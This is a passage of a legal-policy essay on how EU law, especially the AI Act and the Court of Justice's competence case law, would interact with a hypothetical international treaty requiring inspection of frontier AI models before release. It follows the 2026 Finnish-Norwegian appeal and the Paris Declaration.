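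The convention is more likely to matter through consistent interpretation. The conference's recommendations could help judges choose between two readings of the AI Act. The recommendations will not be binding, but the explanatory report says the parties should take them into account in good faith. The number of votes the EU obtains could therefore affect how its law develops.

### Is it too general for frontier AI?

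Critics doubt that the convention can do much about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Private companies build most of these models and test them for months before release, so the convention's exclusion for research and the choice it gives parties about private firms both matter. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, thinks the exemptions for most private-sector activities will probably limit the convention's effectiveness. CAIDP, a group that campaigns on AI policy, was disappointed that the text did not fully cover the systems with the greatest impact, those in the private sector.

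The convention also sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. It requires testing before first use only "where appropriate". Each party must consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses of AI, but only those it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Portfolio reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but mainly signals support for its aims.

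Defenders reply that a framework is supposed to be general. Hoxtell also counts its flexible, technology-neutral principles as a strength, and the Council of Europe's secretary general, Alain Berset, argues that the rules must cover "the evolutions of AI still to come". A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe regretted the unequal treatment of public and private actors, but expected reporting, peer pressure and the conference's interpretations to bring progress. The preamble allows for further treaties on specific issues. Article 25 is already directly useful for frontier AI because it requires parties to exchange information, as appropriate, on risks that emerge in research and in the private sector.

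For now, the critics have the stronger case. Reporting and peer pressure cannot begin until the convention is in force, amendments need every party's acceptance, and a protocol would bind only those who joined it. The United States has signed but not ratified, and China has not signed. The complaint about private firms is weaker in the EU, which chose to apply the convention's principles to them, but in practice the AI Act regulates those firms and would do so without the convention.

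The European Parliament also seems to want something stronger. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that Parliament voted 405 to 133 to call for an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation to cover technologies that affect global security. The EU's claim to exclusive power would not automatically extend to such a treaty. When the member governments approved the Council of Europe's convention, they said that the division of powers over any future AI agreement would depend on that agreement's features.

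## A frontier AI treaty among states: what the case law would mean

Governments took the first steps towards a stronger AI agreement in the autumn of 2026, but none of the texts they signed is a treaty. On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal for tighter control of frontier models. It calls on companies to accept testing before release, and on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

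### Who signed in 2026

The Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 first signatories, who come from 20 countries and the European Commission. Eight of those countries are EU members: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission, so The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* counted the EU itself as a signatory.

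Her signature on the September appeal did not commit the 27 member governments to anything. The Commission represents the EU abroad, but the Council decides what the EU commits itself to. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision to sign a non-binding addition to a memorandum with Switzerland, because the Council had not approved it. The appeal only makes requests, so she probably did not need the Council's approval.

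The appeal does not bind anyone else either. It sets up no agency or testing regime and leaves the thresholds to later negotiation, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

Britain and France did sign the next text, at a meeting that President Macron convened on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. No EU institution signed, so Finland, France and the Netherlands acted for themselves. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The developers among them promised to disclose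 known risks and to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training.

This declaration is also a political commitment. The French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews (2026), and the Canadian technology site BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

EU ministers discussed AI safety in Brussels on 1 December. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said the EU should speak with one voice and push for an international agreement, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, wanted Europe to play an important role in shaping the rules, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. These were statements by individual ministers. Before the EU can open treaty talks, the Council must give it a mandate on the Commission's recommendation.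 The Slovak ministry's account of the meeting, in TASR's *Ministerstvo*, mentions a common position on satellite services and progress reports on two draft laws, but no mandate to negotiate on AI.

The members that signed in Paris probably did not break EU law by signing. Greece broke it by submitting a proposal to the International Maritime Organization, whose rules EU law copies, but the Paris signatories have no comparable body. If Finland asked a future UN institution to adopt a threshold that the EU already regulates, its position would be much closer to Greece's.

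Some critics, including Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, think a treaty is the wrong priority. He told the news agency AWP that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that governments could hold developers to account now by enforcing existing European legislation and laws against hacking. He is right about the delay, but existing EU legislation covers only part of what worries the governments.

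### What the AI Act covers

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models mainly once a developer puts them on the EU market. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 basic calculations, or operations, a rough measure of the model's size. According to a summary of an article by Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, the developer must evaluate the model, test it adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

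The developer evaluates the model. The Commission supervises these duties, can evaluate a model itself, and can require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. But the developer does not need anyone's approval to release a model.

The Act leaves three subjects largely to the members: national security, AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or security purposes, and research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Huijts concludes that incidents in controlled testing environments may fall outside the Act. This gap is serious because several of the incidents that prompted the September appeal happened during testing.

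The EU AI Act's exclusion for research is only partial. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, and it may learn this before training ends. The Act also covers tests in real-world conditions.

Some member states want the EU to go further. Hungary proposed in October that a team of EU experts join developers during development and testing, with the power to slow or stop a risky model, according to the Hungarian news site 444. Finland and Estonia asked for an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and for EU measures for serious incidents, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*.

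### An invented treaty and two lawsuits

Suppose governments later agree a treaty whose main rule is that each party must bar the release of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations until international inspectors have passed it. "Release" means giving anyone outside the developer access to the model, so delivery to an army counts. Canada, Japan and Britain join. The AI Act has not changed and still relies on the developer's own evaluation.

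A developer in Munich trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It carries out the evaluation that the Act requires and reduces the risks it finds. It plans to release the model in June, but the inspectors say they need until September.

In the first lawsuit, Germany has passed a law to carry out the treaty, and the law forbids release until the inspectors finish. The developer asks a German court to set the ban aside because the AI Act would let it release the model in June.

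In the second lawsuit, the Netherlands has passed no such law. A Dutch safety group asks a court in The Hague to order the government to keep the model off the market. The group argues that the AI Act is invalid to the extent that it lets a developer release such a model based on its own evaluation. It has to start in a national court because the deadline for challenging the Act directly expired in 2024.

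### If all 27 members ratify

If every member ratified the treaty but the EU did not join, the treaty would not bind the EU. It could do so only through substitution, which requires the members to have transferred all their powers in the treaty's field to the EU. But members still decide which models their armed forces may use, and the AI Act mostly does not regulate models before release, when the inspectors would do much of their work.

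The drafters could try to change that by limiting the treaty to commercial models and to the moment of release. EU law would then cover most of the treaty's field, and the Commission alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. This would be the best argument for substitution since the GATT. But the more closely the treaty matches the AI Act, the more clearly the ERTA principle forbids the members to conclude it. Unlike with the GATT, the members would have had no right to make the treaty, so the Court of Justice is unlikely to hold that it binds the EU.

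The outcome of the German lawsuit depends on whether the Act sets minimum rules for releasing models, to which members may add, or a complete set. Germany can argue from the wording that the rules are a minimum, because the Act's preamble bars members from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI *systems* unless the Act authorises it, but does not mention models there. Germany could also ask for a consistent interpretation that lets all 27 members meet their treaty obligations.

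The developer would reply that the Act's listed subjects include harmonised rules for placing general-purpose models on the market. If each member could require its own approval, a model might be lawful in Vienna and banned in Munich. The developer has the better argument, although no court appears to have decided the point. If the Court of Justice agreed, the German judge would have to set the ban aside.

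Two exceptions that Germany might invoke would not help it:

- Article 351 does not cover treaties that a member makes after joining the EU, as this one would be.
- The EU treaties let a member introduce stricter rules after harmonisation if new scientific evidence shows a problem specific to that member, but only to protect the environment or the working environment. The risk that developers lose control of a model affects all members alike.

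Germany would then be in breach of the treaty if the developer released the model in June. Canada could hold Germany responsible, but not the EU, much as the Swedish investors could pursue only Romania. The Commission could prevent the breach by restricting the model under its own powers, but only if it found a serious risk at EU level. An unfinished inspection would not be enough.

The Dutch group would lose more quickly. Since the treaty does not bind the EU, the Court of Justice would not review the Act against it. The group could still rely on consistent interpretation. The Act requires developers to evaluate models using protocols that reflect "the state of the art", and a court could read that phrase to include the inspectors' methods. But the Act assigns the evaluation to the developer, and a court could not interpret it to require someone else's approval, so the model could still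 go on sale in June.

### If ten members ratify

Ten members is a realistic number. The leaders of nine were among the first to sign the September appeal or signed in Paris, and Hungary called for an agreement in December.

If seventeen members have not accepted the treaty, substitution is impossible because it requires every member to be a party. Consistent interpretation would also help the ratifying members much less. The Court of Justice took account of MARPOL because it bound all the members, so the Court would have less reason to read the AI Act in the light of this treaty.

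The developer's case against a national ban becomes stronger when only some member states ratify. Suppose Finland ratifies, Belgium does not, and the Munich developer offers its model online through a Belgian subsidiary. Finland would have to block a service that is lawful in Belgium, although the AI Act is meant to create a single market for AI. Finland also could not tell the Court of Justice that all 27 governments wanted the inspections, as Germany could reasonably have done in the first version.

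The Dutch group's challenge to the Act would again fail at the first step, and this time the group would gain little by asking for a favourable interpretation.

The ten might try enhanced cooperation, a procedure that allows nine or more members to adopt EU rules that apply only to them. But members cannot use it where the EU has exclusive competence, and it must not undermine the internal market or create a barrier to trade between members. A ban that applied in only ten of the 27 members would probably do both. The ten would do better to persuade the Commission to propose amending the Act. An amendment would need a qualified majority in the Council and the agreement of the Parliament.

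### If the EU joins

If the EU concludes the treaty, the treaty ranks above the AI Act and binds all 27 members under EU law. Governments outside the EU can also complain to the EU itself about a model released too early.

A German ban would be easier to defend, but still open to challenge. Germany could argue that the Act must give way to the treaty. The developer could cite the Eames chair case, *Kwantum v Vitra*, and argue that only the EU legislature may introduce the inspection requirement, so a member state that acted first would be taking over the legislature's role. Germany could answer that it was only preventing a breach that the EU had failed to prevent.

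The EU would normally avoid this dispute by changing the Act when it joined the treaty. The developer would then have to challenge an EU rule, which would have to respect fundamental rights despite the treaty. If the inspectors rejected the model in a one-line notice because their tests were secret, and the Act made their decision final, the developer would be in much the same position as Mr Kadi in 2001. The Court of Justice could annul the EU ban as it applied to the developer, because nobody had given the developer the reasons or a chance to reply.

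The court would probably accept a ban with proper safeguards. It accepted that freezing a person's money can be proportionate, and a three-month delay for a model with unknown risks is a milder restriction. The EU should therefore ask in the negotiations for reasoned decisions and a way to contest them, including a procedure for secret evidence. These would be much harder to obtain after signature.

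If the EU joins the treaty, that removes the obstacle that defeated the Dutch group in the other versions. If the EU has joined but has not yet changed the Act, the Court of Justice would have to decide whether the group can rely on the treaty. The treaty's rule is far more definite than anything in the Council of Europe's AI convention, because it depends on whether a model's training exceeded 10^26 operations and whether inspectors have passed the model. The drafters would still need to define which operations count, since a developer might train a model in several stages, or on the output of a larger one, and claim that only the last stage mattered.

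The treaty's character may be a bigger problem than its wording. If it lets parties settle disputes by consultation, suspend their obligations or withdraw in an emergency, the Court of Justice could treat it like the GATT. As with the law of the sea, the Court could also find that the treaty governs relations between states and gives individuals no rights. The judges might also return to the reciprocity argument from the WTO cases. If American or Chinese courts did not let private groups enforce the treaty, European developers could face lawsuits that their competitors did not.

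The group could argue that the treaty, unlike a bargain over tariffs, exists to protect the public. That is a fair point, but the group would probably lose. Private claimants have usually lost when they relied on agreements between states, and the EU could settle the matter in advance with a clause excluding direct effect. Even if the group won, the Court could not write an inspection requirement into the Act. It could declare part of the Act invalid and, as it did with the sanctions regulation, give the legislature time to replace it.

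### Could the members sign alone?

Governments that want to move quickly may prefer to conclude the treaty without the EU. Their best argument is national security, which under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The dangers listed in the Paris declaration include cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over models. A government could argue that a treaty against these dangers is a security treaty, and that the AI Act expressly leaves member states' powers over security untouched.

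Under the ERTA principle, the test is a treaty's effect on common rules, whatever its purpose. The treaty would forbid a commercial release that the AI Act allows, so it would alter the scope of EU rules. Similarly, in a 1995 case about a German firm that wanted to export an industrial furnace to Libya, the Court of Justice held that export controls remain part of the EU's trade policy even when a government adopts them for security reasons. In a 2020 case about British access to phone and internet data, it held that a member state cannot escape EU law merely by stating that a measure protects national security.

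The ERTA reply is stronger for the invented treaty, because most models above the threshold will be commercial products and the treaty regulates what companies may sell. The treaty overlaps less with EU law than the Council of Europe's convention does, but it directly contradicts a rule of the AI Act, whereas the convention mostly repeats what the Act already requires.

The members would have a better case if they confined their treaty to what the Act leaves out. They could agree to keep military models from controlling certain weapons, or to let inspectors into laboratories while a model is in training. Inspections would address the testing incidents that caused much of the alarm in 2026, and the signatories in Paris have already made political promises about training and internal use. But members would have to avoid making these inspections a condition for release, since that would bring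 the treaty back into the Act's field.

EU members may not keep their freedom to agree to such inspections. In a 2006 opinion on a convention about court judgments, the Court of Justice said it considers the foreseeable development of EU rules as well as their present content. If the EU adopted Hungary's proposal for a team that can stop development, the members would probably lose the power to make a separate treaty on laboratory inspections. Even a formal proposal from the Commission could strengthen the EU's claim to that power.

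The Council can also authorise members to conclude a treaty that falls within the EU's exclusive powers, as it did with the ILO's convention on chemicals. Members could then sign lawfully, without facing a case from the Commission. The authorisation would not make the treaty binding on the EU or change the AI Act, so the Munich developer could still challenge a German ban unless the Council and the Parliament also amended the Act.

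If EU member states signed without authorisation, the treaty would still bind them towards Canada and Japan. The Commission could take them to court and demand that they withdraw. In the meantime, the developer could rely on EU law to challenge any national ban.

### Three ways to draft around the problem

The simplest remedy is an accession clause that lets a regional body join the treaty. Several UN environmental treaties contain such a clause, and an AI treaty could include the same one. Under the 1985 ozone convention, for example, a regional body and its members decide between them who is responsible for which obligations, and they may not exercise the same rights at the same time. With similar rules in an AI treaty, an outside government would know whom to hold responsible for a model released too early.

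Outside governments may object to the number of votes the EU would have in the new institution. They may also worry about delay, since the EU was slow to ratify even the Council of Europe's convention, which demanded much less of it. Joining also does not by itself impose obligations on a developer. Until the legislature changes the AI Act, the developer can argue that the Act still allows release, and the Dutch group may be unable to enforce the treaty.

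The second remedy is to write the inspection into the AI Act, though its effect would depend on the wording. A promise in the preamble to respect the treaty would probably achieve nothing, as the aluminium foil and banana cases suggest. A clause leaving the members' treaties unaffected would protect a national ban to some extent, but the Court of Justice limited such a clause in the road haulage case by adding conditions. An article in the main text that forbids developers to place a model above 10^26 operations on the market without the inspectors' approval would work directly. The Munich developer would then break EU law by releasing the model in June, and the Dutch group would not need to challenge the Act.

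The EU can do this by ordinary legislation, without waiting to join the treaty. It has already amended its AI rules once, with the Council giving final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The EU could require inspections in all 27 member states even if only ten had ratified the treaty, just as its export controls apply in Cyprus, which did not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. But the inspectors would have to agree to examine models from countries outside the treaty.

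This approach has two drawbacks. The EU could repeal the article at any time, and outside governments would have no claim against the EU for doing so, although they could still hold its member states to the treaty. If the article automatically followed every later change to the treaty, the new institution could alter EU law without a vote in the Parliament. The legislature could avoid this by referring to the treaty as it stood on a given date and updating the reference itself, but the Act would then sometimes lag behind the treaty.

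The third remedy is a joint inspection agreement, like the one between the IAEA, Euratom and Euratom's members. The states would accept the ban on release in the main treaty. The EU, its members and the new inspectorate would conclude a separate agreement on inspections, under which the Commission would share developers' documents and evaluation results, and the inspectors could check them independently. This suits a treaty that admits only states, and Støre's comparison with the IAEA in September suggests this approach.

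However, Euratom already had inspectors to offer the IAEA, whereas Finland and Estonia are still calling for an EU capacity to test frontier models. Other governments might also repeat the Soviet objection to self-inspection. A joint agreement would give inspectors access to information but would not change the AI Act's rule on release, so the EU would also need to amend the Act.

The best solution is therefore an accession clause in the treaty and an operative article in the AI Act. The clause would make the EU answerable to other governments, and the article would settle both lawsuits in advance. If the other governments refused to admit the EU, the Council could authorise the member states to ratify, and the article would give the treaty effect within the EU.

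The EU has a reason to settle its role before talks start. The exception that let member states finish their own talks on lorry drivers' hours would not cover a frontier AI treaty, because the AI Act already exists. Britain wants to broker a global agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The EU has its own G20 seat, alongside France, Germany and Italy, so it could take part from the start if the Council gave the Commission a mandate. EU leaders plan to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, The Brussels Times reported after their November meeting in Dublin.
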